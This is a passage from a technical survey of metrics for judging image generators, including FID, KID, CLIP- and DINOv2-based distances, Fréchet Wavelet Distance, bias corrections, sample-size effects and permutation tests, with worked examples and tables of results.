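For vectors of length 1, the squared difference in second moments can't exceed 2, so differences beyond the means add at most about 0.1 to the score. At least 0.62 of the full version's score of 0.721 therefore comes from the distance between the two average CLIP vectors. This simple comparison of CLIP features gave the right result where FID and KID on Inception features gave the wrong one, which suggests that the network made the difference.

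### Network or distance?

To separate the effect of the network from that of the distance, we can compare scores that differ in only one of them. In the bedroom table, FD-DINOv2 and the kernel distance, which uses KID's cubic polynomial kernel, share the same network. They order the eight generators identically except for one swap between neighbours, for a rank correlation of 0.98. On CIFAR-10 the correlation is 0.99, and on faces it rounds to 1. FID and FD-DINOv2 use the same distance on different networks, and on the bedrooms their correlation is −0.24. Stein and colleagues also found that Fréchet and kernel distances on the same features ranked the models almost identically, for all the networks they tried.

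The choice of network includes its size and version, so the name "CLIP distance" does not fully specify a metric. Stein and colleagues found that distances computed with a smaller CLIP network, ViT-B/32, matched human judgement on ImageNet much less closely than those computed with ViT-L/14.

The choice of distance can still matter if the distance discards too much information. Stein and colleagues also tried a formula that approximates the sliced Wasserstein distance using only the two means and the average squared length of the vectors in each set. It needed fewer images than FID, but it correlated poorly with human judgement on various networks and did not change when the images became less varied.

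Gallegati and colleagues tested three networks, each with two distances. They took images that people had already rated for quality, from ten generators including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2. They grouped the images by generator and by rating, computed the distance from each group to real photographs, and correlated that distance with the group's average rating. In a separate test, people rated how much worse damaged pictures looked than the originals. The sliced distances in the table are APEX, the score that Gallegati and colleagues propose.

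| Network | Distance | Types of damage detected | Correlation with ratings of damage | Correlation with ratings of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Fréchet (FID) | 87.2% | 0.847 | 0.371 |
| Inception-v3 | Kernel (KID) | 89.4% | 0.807 | 0.126 |
| CLIP | Kernel (CMMD) | 96.7% | 0.804 | 0.626 |
| CLIP | Sliced Wasserstein | 96.7% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| DINOv2 | Kernel | 93.3% | 0.649 | 0.707 |
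| DINOv2 | Sliced Wasserstein | 93.3% | 0.812 | 0.705 |

For generated images, replacing Inception with CLIP or DINOv2 made a large difference, while changing the distance computed on CLIP or DINOv2 features made almost none. The detection rates follow the same pattern. The gap between FID and KID in the last column is only weak evidence of an exception, because the p-values imply only about 20 groups of images and neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

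On the ratings of damage, however, FID did best. With DINOv2 features, the choice of distance changed the correlation from 0.649 to 0.812, more than any change of network did for the sliced distance. FID was first tested on kinds of damage such as noise and blur, and Inception features respond to them well. So in these data, the network matters more than the distance for how generators rank, but not for how well simple damage is tracked.

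Practice has changed less than this evidence might suggest. Gallegati and colleagues wrote in 2026 that traditional FID-type scores remain the gold standard. Newer networks have supplemented FID more than they have replaced it. Berthet and colleagues still built MIND on Inception features, and *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* averages Fréchet distances over five networks. An average over networks depends less on what any one network misses, but it also hides which network caused a change in the score.

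Computing time is one reason for the slow change. Veeramacheneni and colleagues measured about 526 images per second for FID and 53 for FD-DINOv2. Stein and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to compute DINOv2 features for 50,000 images on one older graphics processor. That is much less time than generating the images takes, but it adds up when a team checks hundreds of versions of a model during training.

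### A distance without a trained network

The Fréchet Wavelet Distance (FWD) of Veeramacheneni and colleagues avoids the bias that a trained network may bring by using a fixed formula instead, the Haar wavelet transform. One step of the transform splits an image into a half-size version, made by averaging neighbouring pixels, and three sets of differences between neighbours, in the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. Repeating the step on every resulting part, for four rounds in total, gives 4⁴ = 256 frequency bands. FWD is computed by taking the Fréchet distance between real and generated images in each band and averaging over the bands.

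FWD is not biased towards ImageNet categories. Veeramacheneni and colleagues tested a stronger version of the selection trick, choosing 50,000 images from a large set to minimise FID. FID fell by about 50% and FD-DINOv2 by about 2%, while FWD stayed the same.

On one comparison, FWD supported FID against FD-DINOv2. The generators were BigGAN and a diffusion model called EDM, both making ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide:

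| Generator | FID | KID | FWD | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 5.13 | 0.0024 | 0.441 | 170.6 |
| EDM | 12.30 | 0.0108 | 1.160 | 113.7 |

Veeramacheneni and colleagues found the FD-DINOv2 result surprising, because FID ought to work best on ImageNet. The result is a reason not to assume that FD-DINOv2 is right whenever it contradicts FID. But it does not show that FID is right, since their human judges compared other generators. FWD's agreement isn't strong evidence either, because FWD measures patterns of brightness and colour, not what a picture shows.

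One human test used the faces described earlier, where FWD agreed with people and FID did not. Another used photographs of crops. On the crops, FID and FD-DINOv2 ranked the ImageNet-assisted GAN above DDGAN, while FWD and the judges ranked DDGAN higher. FWD's margin was small, at 1.36 against 1.44. The judges' error rates were 57% and 50%, so they could hardly tell either generator's pictures from real ones. Another test compared four versions of Stable Diffusion. FWD and the users put version 3.5 first, while FID and FD-DINOv2 gave version 1.5 a better score than 3.5.

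The tests by Gallegati and colleagues were less favourable. FWD's correlation with human ratings was 0.844 for damaged pictures, almost the same as FID's, but only 0.245 for generated ones. With 1,000 images, it detected 56.7% of the types of damage, the lowest rate of any distance tested. A fixed transform removes the bias of a training set, but someone still has to choose which image properties count, and wavelets give no special weight to objects.

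### Resizing and compression

The steps before the network are effectively part of the feature extractor, because they help determine which vector an image gets. Researchers often shrink the original photographs to make a training set, for example from 1,024 to 256 pixels, and the evaluation then resizes all the images to fit Inception. The first section described the harm that careless resizing can do at this second step.

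The first step, resizing the images, also affects the score. Stein and colleagues obtained an FID of 5.30 for StyleGAN2-ADA on faces, while the developers had reported 4.30. The whole difference came from the method for shrinking the real photographs. Stein and colleagues used a Lanczos filter, which takes a weighted average over a wide area, while the developers used a box filter, which averages the pixels in each small square.

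To make scores comparable, Parmar and colleagues released Clean-FID, a standard procedure that always uses the same filter and widens it the more an image is shrunk. This removes one source of error but doesn't fix the problems with the features. Jayasumana and colleagues resized their images this way, and FID still rated the damaged pictures as better.

File compression has a similar effect. JPEG discards fine detail that people rarely notice and leaves faint traces in the picture. Parmar and colleagues found that GANs trained on JPEG photographs do not fully reproduce these traces. Saving the generated images as JPEG files adds the traces and brings the images closer to the training set. For one generator, this lowered FID from 4.00 to 3.48, although compression can only remove information from a picture.

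In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) examined how much such details affect a ranking. They trained six models of different types and sizes on artificial 32-pixel images and saved them every five epochs (passes through the training data). They compared the metrics' rankings of these models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two metrics order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they order every pair in opposite ways. A τ of 0.85 means about 7% of the pairs are reversed.

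| Pair of metrics | Kendall's τ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| FID and KID | 0.851 | 7.4% |
| FID and Clean-FID | 0.870 | 6.5% |
| KID and Clean-FID | 0.968 | 1.6% |

FID and Clean-FID compute the same distance on the same network and differ only in how they prepare the images. Changing the preparation reversed the order of nearly as many pairs of models as switching from FID to KID did. The models were similar and late in training, so small differences decided their order, and all the images had to be enlarged roughly ninefold for Inception.

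Betzalel and colleagues also ranked the trained models by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. They could calculate this because the artificial images came from a model that gives the exact probability of each image. The τ between this ranking and each metric's ranking was 0.70 for FID, 0.78 for KID and 0.79 for Clean-FID. Clean-FID differs from FID only in how it resizes images, and with that change the Fréchet distance did as well as the kernel distance.

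## How many images are needed, and when is a gap more than noise?

Even when two teams use the same network and resizing, their scores depend on how many images each used. Sampling introduces two kinds of error. *Bias* is the gap between the true distance and the average score over many repeated samples. *Variance* describes how widely those scores scatter around their average. Generating a second batch of the same size reveals the scatter but not the bias, because both batches have the same bias.

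### Why FID from a sample is too high

Suppose a generator is perfect, so its true FID is zero. The mean of n feature vectors still differs slightly from the true mean, and the average squared difference is the total variance of the features divided by n. The sample covariance also differs from the true covariance. FID can't be negative, so these errors always make the score too high. Most of the excess comes from the covariance, because its 2.1 million entries are all estimated from the same n images. An imperfect generator also scores too high on average, because errors in its estimated covariance lower the average of the matrix square root, which the formula subtracts.

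A simple case gives the size of the effect. Take d uncorrelated Gaussian features with standard deviation 1 in the reference distribution, which we know exactly, and standard deviation s in the generator's output. When n is much larger than d, the average excess is about

excess = s × d(d + 1)/(4n) + s² × d/n

With 2,048 features, 50,000 images and s = 1, the excess is 21. Inception features vary much less and along fewer directions, so their excess is far smaller. But it still grows with the square of the number of features, and it still depends on s, so a generator with too little variety gets a smaller penalty than one with too much.

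Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove the general result for Gaussian features and a known reference. The bias can reach a multiple of d²/n, while the scatter is only about √(d/n). They also recount an example that Bińkowski and colleagues built in 2018 from exactly Gaussian data with 2,048 features, in which FID computed from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order. The formula above produces the same kind of failure:

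| Generator | Standard deviation s | True distance | Average score, 50,000 images | Average score, 200,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little variety | 0.9 | 20.5 | 39.4 | 25.2 |
| Too much variety | 1.095 | 18.5 | 41.5 | 24.2 |

The second generator is closer to the reference, but it needs more than about 100,000 images to score better than the first. Generating a fresh batch of 50,000 would not help, because scores vary by less than 0.1 between batches and nearly every batch would rank the two generators in the same wrong order.

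### Does the bias change real rankings?

In 2020, Chong and Forsyth showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that FID's bias is close to K/n, where n is the number of images and K is a constant that depends on the generator. When they plotted FID against 1/n for several GANs, they got straight lines with very different slopes. Those GANs made different kinds of images, so their scores would not normally be compared. More worryingly, when they trained two copies of the same small network, a DCGAN, which copy had the lower FID depended on n. They concluded that no comparison at a fixed n is reliable.

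Later measurements suggest that this claim is too strong. Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images with each of seven ImageNet models, including GANs, diffusion models and models that build an image piece by piece. The ordinary FID was too high by 3.59 on average with 10,000 images and by 0.63 with 50,000. But the error was nearly the same for all seven models, with a standard deviation of 0.13 at 10,000 images and 0.03 at 50,000. Since an error shared by every model doesn't change their order, the bias at 50,000 images is mainly a concern for rankings that rest on a gap of about 0.1 or less.

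The developers' published scores support this. Among models that produce images of the same size, published and bias-corrected FIDs rank the models in the same order. The smallest gap between two models' published FIDs in these comparisons was 0.22.

The bias still distorts how much better one model looks than another, and the distortion grows as models improve. Chen and colleagues put the corrected FID of one small diffusion model at 0.33, compared with a published score of 0.97, so about two thirds of the published score is probably bias. At 512 pixels, StyleGAN-XL and the best diffusion model have published scores of 2.41 and 1.21, a ratio of two. Their corrected scores are 1.75 and 0.64, a ratio of nearly three.

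With batches of 50,000 images, the random variation in FID is smaller than its bias. Chong and Forsyth drew 50 batches of that size from each of five GANs and found that the standard deviation of FID was between 0.04 and 0.06. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of up to about 0.08, so a gap of 0.05 between two models could easily be sampling noise, while a gap of 0.5 is much too large to be.

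### Extrapolated and debiased FID

Because the bias is close to K/n, we can remove it using scores from two different sample sizes, without knowing K. Suppose a generator has a true FID of 2.0 and K is 33,000. We split 45,000 images into groups of 15,000 and 30,000. Their FIDs are 4.2 and 3.1 on average. Twice the second score minus the first is 2.0, the true value.

Chong and Forsyth used a steadier version of this idea. They computed FID at 15 sample sizes n between 5,000 and 50,000 and fitted a straight line against 1/n. They call the line's value at 1/n = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many images, FID∞. To check the method, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000, and the predictions were accurate. Spacing the sample sizes evenly in n worked better than spacing them evenly in 1/n, which put most of the points at small sizes, where FID is noisiest.

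Chong and Forsyth also reduced the noise by changing the generator's input. A generator usually starts from independent random numbers, which leave gaps and clusters. They used a *Sobol sequence* instead, a list of points that fills the space evenly. This cut the scatter of FID by about a quarter for DCGAN and for BigGAN on ImageNet, but hardly at all for ProGAN, another GAN.

Extrapolating with a straight line removes only the 1/n part of the bias, leaving terms that shrink like 1/n², 1/n³, and so on. Chen and colleagues propose two further corrections. VALE fits a curve that includes the higher terms and gives less weight to the small, noisy samples. VALE₂, for example, removes the 1/n and 1/n² terms. RTD (relative Taylor debiasing) uses a series instead of extrapolation. It makes a rough estimate of the covariance from part of the images, writes the matrix square root as a series around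 that estimate, and computes each term from separate groups of images. The product of errors from independent groups averages zero, which is also why KID leaves out each image's similarity to itself.

For Gaussian features, these are the worst-case errors, without constant factors:

| Estimate | Error with n images | How n must grow with d for a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | √(d/n) + d²/n | d² |
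| FID∞ | √(d/n) + d³/n² | d^(3/2) |
| VALE₂ | √(d/n) + d⁴/n³ | d^(4/3) |
| RTD | √(d/n) | d |

Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the growth rate in the last row. These rates don't give the number of images needed for a real evaluation, partly because Inception features are far from Gaussian.

In the ImageNet experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real features. The true distances are unknown, so they treated an RTD estimate from 300,000 images as the truth and measured errors on separate batches. The table shows errors averaged over the seven generators. The features have different scales, so errors can be compared only within a row.

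| Features | Images | Ordinary | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| DINOv2 | 10,000 | 40.6 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 20.6 |
| DINOv2 | 50,000 | 6.94 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| CLIP | 50,000 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

At 50,000 images, every correction removes most of the error in all three feature spaces. On Inception features, VALE₂ with 10,000 images is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD fails badly at 10,000 images because its rough first estimate comes from too few images for the series to converge.

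Treating an RTD estimate as the true value could favour RTD. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison using FID∞ and the ordinary FID of the 300,000 images as the true value, and RTD still had the smallest error on Inception features at 50,000 images. But its lead over VALE₂ is smaller than the variation between generators. The evidence for using a correction is much stronger than the evidence for any particular one. Each correction takes at most two seconds to compute once the features exist.

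### KID is unbiased, but it can still be noisy

KID has no such bias, so its average over many samples is right, but a single score can still be far off, as the two-point example showed.

Computing KID on subsets of the images, as is standard, adds avoidable noise. When the real and generated distributions are the same, KID's standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of image pairs used. The usual subsets use only 1/25 of the available pairs, so the standard deviation is about five times larger. The increase is small when the distributions clearly differ, because most of the variation then comes from which images were sampled. The extra noise therefore most affects good generators, whose scores are hardest to separate.

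Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured how often a change goes undetected because of such noise. They shrank a cloud of 780 Inception feature vectors by 10% and compared it with the features of another 780 real images, using a permutation test with KID's kernel. The test detected the shrinkage in 4 of 20 runs, although it detected an equally large shift of the whole cloud in all 20.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, generated chest X-rays for patients of a given age, sex and race, and scored each combination separately. The rarest combinations have fewer than 100 real images. To see how sample size alone affects a score, they computed FID and KID on smaller and smaller sets of real and generated images for the same combination, using features from RadImageNet, a network trained on medical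 scans.

FID was 12.3% higher with 150 images than with 600, and 25.1% higher with 60. With 50 images, it was higher in all 32 combinations of patient group and generator tested. On the same images, KID changed by less than 1% on average and was higher in 18 of the 32 combinations, about what chance would produce.

When Ibrahim and colleagues extrapolated from 150 images in cases where they had many more, they closed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample score. The network produces 2,048 features, and a covariance matrix from fewer than 2,048 images can't show variation in every direction. At these sample sizes, the excess in the score is no longer linear in 1/n.

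The rankings were more reliable than the values. The bias was nearly the same for all the groups, and correcting for it left the best generator unchanged in at least 41 of 42. KID gave the same best generator in 38. The four disagreements could come from noise in KID or from the different weight it gives to each moment, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. Ibrahim and colleagues compare generators only within the same patient group and at equal sample sizes, because a rare group can get a worse FID simply by being small.

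### How many images does MIND need?

Berthet and colleagues tested how often a distance puts image sets in the right order at a given n. They saved a diffusion model at five points during training on 64-pixel ImageNet images and generated 50,000 images from each version. They then drew n images from each version and n real ones, computed the five distances, and checked whether their order matched the order of training. They repeated this 512 times for each of several values of n between 10 and 10,000. The share of trials with any mistake in the order is the *probability of misordering*.

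Berthet and colleagues conclude that MIND separates training checkpoints more reliably than FID when samples are small. A sliced FID and an MMD with a Gaussian kernel performed about as well as MIND. Since the sliced FID uses only means and covariances, most of MIND's advantage in this test seems to come from slicing, and little from its sensitivity to the whole shape of the distribution.

A second test used real photographs with increasing amounts of damage, so that the right order was certain:

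- Gaussian blur, with a width from 0.2 to 1 pixel
- five faint squares on each picture, with an opacity from 5% to 20%
- a share of celebrity faces mixed in with the ImageNet pictures, from 1% to 10%

With 5,000 or more images, MIND and the MMD ranked the levels of damage equally well, while FID did worse on all three kinds of damage. These results don't extend to KID, because Berthet and colleagues did not test its cubic kernel.

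A third test measured how often two sets of real images are at least as far apart as a real set and a generated one. MIND reliably separated generated from real images with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000.

MIND is also biased. Two samples of real photographs don't give identical sorted lists, so even a perfect generator scores above zero. But along one line, each batch gives n numbers for estimating a single distribution, which is much easier than estimating 2.1 million covariances. If the bias is similar for every set, it also matters little in a test that only checks the order of the sets.

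These tests support using MIND with 5,000 images to follow a model through training, but they don't show that it can generally replace FID with 50,000. The checkpoints came from one model on one collection, and successive checkpoints often differ more than two competing models do. Berthet and colleagues also found that MIND with 1,000 images tracked the number of training steps better than FID with 50,000. This is evidence for MIND only if every further step improves the model, which may not be true late in training.

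### Testing a generator against real images

To tell whether a distance is large, we can compare it with the distance between two sets of real images, each containing the same number of images, n, as the sets being evaluated. *What FID Hides* reports this baseline for Inception features of CIFAR-10. The FID between two real sets was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each and 1.99 with 25,000. Both scores are about 49,000/n, as the K/n rule predicts. A perfect generator would therefore get an FID of about 20 with 2,500 images in each set, but the same score with 25,000 would be a clear failure.

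Splitting the reference set repeatedly gives the baseline's standard deviation as well as its mean. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski expressed KID in units of this standard deviation. A small shift of the features moved KID by at least nine standard deviations, while a rotation at least as large in transport distance moved it by less than one. They warn that duplicate images in a collection change this scale.

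The permutation test from the first section turns the baseline into a probability. With B shuffles of the labels, it is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the actual one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the true labelling as one of the arrangements, since it would be just another shuffle if the two distributions were equal. If none of 499 shuffles gives a distance as large as the actual one, p is 1/500, or 0.002. With 99 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.01, however bad the generator is.

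The test also accounts for FID's upward bias. Every shuffled pair of sets has the same size as the original pair, so it has nearly the same bias, and only a distance beyond that bias counts as evidence. The test is valid for any distance, but it takes less computation with KID because a program can compute the table of similarities once and add up different entries for each shuffle. For FID, it must compute new covariances and a new matrix square root every time.

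After each shuffle, we have to redo every step that depends on the labels. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that if we instead subtract each set's own mean once, before shuffling, the actual sets have no difference in means, but the shuffled sets generally do. This makes the shuffled distances too large, so the test can miss a real difference.

A small p means that the generator's images differ detectably from real ones, which is nearly always true. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski made ten comparisons of real models and collections, and every kernel they tried detected the difference each time, except for one kernel that missed one pair. A large p doesn't prove that the generator is good, because the sample may be too small or the distance insensitive to the kind of error.

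### Comparing two generators

Developers usually want to know which of two generators is closer to the real images, and this requires a confidence interval for the difference between the two distances. Running a permutation test on each generator doesn't answer the question, since both may differ detectably from the reference set. Comparing the p-values doesn't help either, because a p-value depends on the sample size n as well as on the distance.

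Such an interval is hard to build for an exact Wasserstein distance. Gao and colleagues explain that the scores follow a bell curve for large n, but the curve is centred on the average score at that n, which can be far from the true distance. The average approaches the true distance slowly, at a rate of n^(−1/d). Both generators are also compared with the same real images, so the errors in their scores are correlated, and there is no known formula for that correlation.

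KID is easier to handle. When two generators are scored against the same real images, the average similarity among those images appears in both scores and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Using the same real images also cancels some of the noise in the remaining terms. Statisticians have worked out confidence intervals for kernel distances of this type.

Gao and colleagues use a similar cancellation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a generator that assigns a probability density to every image, this divergence is the average over real images of log p(x) − log m(x), where p is the unknown true density and m is the generator's. Subtracting the first generator's divergence from the second's removes log p(x), which can't be computed, and leaves the average of log m₁(x) − log m₂(x) over the test images. A positive value favours the first generator. Because this is an average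 of one number per image, its standard error gives an interval. Gao and colleagues prove that, among *f-divergences*, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its rescaled versions allow this cancellation.

For the diffusion model from the first section, whose FID was better with 100 sampling steps than with 50, the method estimated a difference in Kullback–Leibler divergence of −17.02, with an interval from −17.40 to −16.63. The interval excludes zero, so the test images give strong evidence for the 100-step version, in agreement with FID. But it does not put a margin of error on the gap in FID. The method also needs the generator's density, which can be computed for many diffusion models but generally not for GANs.

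For FID, the practical option is to generate several independent batches from each model, correct each score for bias, and report the spread. That spread captures only the noise from sampling images. When comparing training methods, the spread between separately trained copies of a model also matters. Dufour and colleagues found that such copies differ enough to fill a 25-place ranking.

### What a report has to state

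Other people can check a ranking if the report gives them enough to repeat the calculation and judge the size of the gaps:

- the number of generated and real images, which real images they were, and whether every model faced the same ones
- the network, its version, and the method of resizing
- the estimate, such as ordinary FID, FID∞ or a debiased version, and for KID the number and size of the subsets and whether the calculation is the unbiased one
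- the distance between two sets of real images at the same n
- the spread over repeated batches, and separately over training runs if the claim is about a training method
- for a test, the number of shuffles and the p-value

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ask authors who use a kernel distance to report which changes their kernel detects at their sample size. A KID close to zero from 1,000 images is much weaker evidence that two batches are similar if the kernel would miss a 10% loss of variety at that sample size.

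## Which kinds of difference do Wasserstein distances and KID score alike?

FID and KID both rise when the average feature vector of the generated batch moves away from that of the reference set. For this kind of difference, one is close to a fixed multiple of the other. FID is the squared distance between the two means plus the Bures term, which compares spread and correlation. KID, by the identity we derived from its kernel, is

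KID = (3/d) × ‖difference in means‖² + (3/d²) × ‖difference in second moments‖² + (1/d³) × ‖difference in third moments‖²

If only the means differ, the Bures term is zero and KID is about 3/d times FID, or 0.0015 times FID with 2,048 features. The shift also changes the raw second and third moments, which adds to KID. A difference in spread raises both distances too, but KID multiplies it by 3/d², which is 2,048 times smaller than 3/d with the same features.

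The two distances therefore rank two generators the same way if the gap in means determines both scores. They also agree if the gap in means makes up about the same share of FID for both generators, because the generator with the larger FID then also has the larger gap. They can disagree if one generator's error is mostly in its mean and the other's is mostly in its spread.

### Three errors of the same Wasserstein size

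The weights alone don't settle how much a difference counts, because the second moments have d² entries and the means only d. An example with exact answers helps. Let the reference distribution have 2,048 uncorrelated Gaussian features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take three generated distributions that each get one thing wrong:

- The shifted batch has a mean of 0.1 in every feature, so the whole cloud has moved by a vector of squared length 20.48.
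- The shrunk batch has a standard deviation of 0.9 in every feature, so it has lost 10% of its spread.
- The stretched batch has a standard deviation of 5.53 in one feature and is correct in all the others.

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance to the reference is 20.48 for all of them. FID is also 20.48, because the Fréchet formula is exact for Gaussians. The other distances are:

| Distance | Shifted | Shrunk | Stretched |
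|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Wasserstein-2, and FID | 20.48 | 20.48 | 20.48 |
| Squared sliced Wasserstein | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| KID | 0.030 | 0.00005 | 0.0006 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel with σ = 64 | 0.0030 | 0.0014 | 0.00002 |

The bandwidth of 64 is the typical distance between two points of the reference distribution, so it is what the median rule would choose.

KID for the shifted batch comes almost entirely from the term (3/2,048) × 20.48 = 0.03. In the shrunk batch, each feature has a variance of 0.81 instead of 1, which changes 2,048 of the 4.2 million second moments by 0.19 and leaves the rest unchanged. The squared differences add up to 74, and multiplying by 3/2,048² gives 0.00005, about 1/570 of the KID for the shifted batch.

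In this example, a generator that returned the mean vector every time would have an FID of 2,048, a hundred times worse than the shifted batch's, but its KID would be 0.0015, twenty times better.

The Wasserstein distances give different results for the stretched batch. FID counts the stretch in full, but the sliced distance and MIND are about 66 times lower for the stretch than for the shift, because a random direction contains very little of any one feature. KID is twelve times higher for the stretched batch than for the shrunk one, because it squares the differences in variance, and the square of one difference of 29.5 is larger than the sum of the squares of 2,048 differences of 0.19. The same thing happens if every pair of features has a correlation of about 0.014, since that stretches the cloud along the direction in which all the features rise together.

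Unlike this Gaussian, real Inception features are never negative, have unequal variances and are correlated. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski estimate that their effective dimension, a measure of how many directions carry the variation, is about 266 on CIFAR-10. With fewer directions, a change in spread falls on fewer and larger entries of the covariance, which raises its weight in KID, but a small total variance lowers that weight. The factor of 570 therefore applies only to the example, and the gap on real features has to be measured by experiment.

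### Why a change of spread nearly cancels in a kernel distance

Kernel distances in general respond weakly to the shrunk batch because of its geometry. Two points from the reference distribution lie about 64 apart, and two points from the shrunk batch lie about 57.6 apart. A point from one and a point from the other lie 60.9 apart, almost exactly halfway between those two distances. So a real image is closer to a typical generated image than to another real one.

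The squared MMD adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With the Gaussian kernel, the average is 0.607 within the reference distribution, 0.667 within the shrunk batch and 0.636 between the two. The averages within the sets differ by 0.060, but the squared MMD is only 0.0014 because the average between the sets is close to their midpoint. For the shifted batch, the average is 0.607 within each set and 0.605 between them. The average between the sets is below both of the others, so the two differences add up instead of nearly cancelling.

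Chen (2026) describes the same pattern in *Cursive*, a survey of tests for high-dimensional data. The set with less spread forms an inner layer and the set with more spread an outer one. Points in the outer layer are so far apart that their nearest neighbours tend to lie in the inner layer. Average similarity is higher than expected by chance within the inner set and lower within the outer set. An MMD between sets of equal size depends only on the sum of these two averages, so the differences can cancel. A test that keeps the averages separate avoids this. In a simulation with 100 points per set, such a test kept detecting a small change of scale in up to 30,000 dimensions, while the MMD and the energy distance lost much of their power as the dimension grew.

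The cancellation is less complete for a Gaussian kernel than for KID's. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that, for Gaussian features with equal means and a wide bandwidth, the squared MMD is approximately

[(difference in total variance)² + 2 × ‖difference in covariance‖²] / 4σ⁴

The shrunk batch has 389 less total variance than the reference. The square of that difference is about 151,000, while the covariance term contributes only 148. The Gaussian kernel picks up the difference in total variance because it uses the distance between two points, which depends on how far each lies from the centre. KID's kernel uses only the dot product x·y, so its formula has no term for the squared difference in total variance.

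A Gaussian kernel should therefore miss some changes. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) cites a proof that, with a fixed number of images and a growing number of features, the MMD and the energy distance detect only differences in the means and in the total variance. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019), which contains the proof by Zhu and Shao mentioned earlier, reaches a similar conclusion. So a change in the correlations that keeps the total variance the same should be hard to detect with either kind of kernel.

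### How small samples hide a real difference

The true Wasserstein distance counts the shift and the shrinkage equally, but in practice researchers estimate it from samples. Sampling noise also affects the estimate, so whether the difference is detectable depends on its size relative to the noise.

With 780 images per set, the KID of the shrunk batch is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. In the Gaussian example, the KID between two perfect samples of n images each scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about √(72/d)/n, which is 0.00024 for n = 780. The shifted batch has a KID of 0.030, more than a hundred standard deviations from zero, while the shrunk batch has a KID of 0.00005, a fifth of one standard deviation. By this estimate, a test with KID would need a few dozen images to detect the shift and roughly 12,000 in each set to detect the shrinkage reliably.

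A simulation by Chen for *What FID Hides* fits this estimate. It used 100 Gaussian features, 1,000 points per set and a shrinkage of 5%, for which the formulas give a true KID of 0.0003 and noise of 0.0008. KID detected the shrinkage in 8.3% of trials, compared with the test's 5% false-alarm rate, while FID detected it in 75%.

With FID, the trouble is the one the previous section described: a batch with less spread also has a smaller sampling error. Suppose two samples of real images have an FID of B, which is entirely sampling error, and a total variance of T. If we now pull every point of one sample towards its mean, so that the spread is c times what it was, the matrix square root in the formula also becomes c times as large. Putting this into the Fréchet formula and leaving out the tiny difference in means gives

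FID = c × B + (1 − c)² × T

The first part is the sampling error, which falls as c falls, and the second is the true distance. For a mild shrinkage, the drop in sampling error can be larger than the true distance.

Chen ran this experiment with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images in each set. FID was 19.50 for two sets of real images and 19.43 after shrinking one of them by 10%, so the less varied set scored slightly better. The formula accounts for this if the total variance is about 188, because the shrinkage then lowers the sampling error by 1.95 and raises the true distance by 1.88. With the same variance, the formula gives an FID of about 23 for both a 20% shrinkage and a 10% expansion, and Chen found nearly equal values for these two cases. With 25,000 images in each set, where two real sets score 1.99, a 10% shrinkage would raise FID to about 3.7.

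A permutation test on FID can still detect the shrinkage even when it lowers the score. Each shuffled set is half real and half shrunk points, so its covariance is about 90% of the original, and two such sets would have an FID of about 17.6. The actual FID of 19.43 is higher. The test can therefore detect a difference even when comparing scores alone would rank the worse batch first.

### Matched changes on real features

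Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's experiment with altered samples of 780 images extends the example to real features. They ran each test 20 times, or 50 times for some cases with intermediate results, and did the same on music and audio features.

The changes match the ones above. The shift moves the cloud by a tenth of its radius, where the radius is the square root of the total variance. The shrinkage pulls every point 10% closer to the mean, which gives the same Wasserstein-2 distance as the shift. The rotation keeps the mean and total variance. Only the Fréchet lower bound on its distance could be computed, and this was 1.07 to 1.37 times the distance of the shift.

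On the Inception features of CIFAR-10, the tests detected the changes in this many runs:

| Distance | Shift | Shrinkage | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KID's cubic kernel | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Gaussian kernel, median rule | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Gaussian kernel, narrow bandwidth | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 26 of 50 |
| Fréchet distance, 390 images per set | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

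The narrow bandwidth sets σ² to a twentieth of the median squared distance.

The results follow the prediction closely. The Fréchet distance detected the shift and the shrinkage equally often, and the rotation slightly more often, as expected if the rotation is slightly larger. It missed more shifts than the kernels did, but it was computed from half as many images, fewer than the number of features. The Gaussian kernel with the median rule detected the shift in mean and the shrinkage in total variance but missed the rotation, which changes neither. KID's kernel detected only the shift.

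KID's results were similar on the other collections. On Inception features of STL-10, another set of small photographs, its kernel detected the shift in all 20 runs, the shrinkage in 5 and the rotation in 2. On the music and audio features, it detected the shrinkage in at most 3 of 20 runs and the rotation in at most 2.

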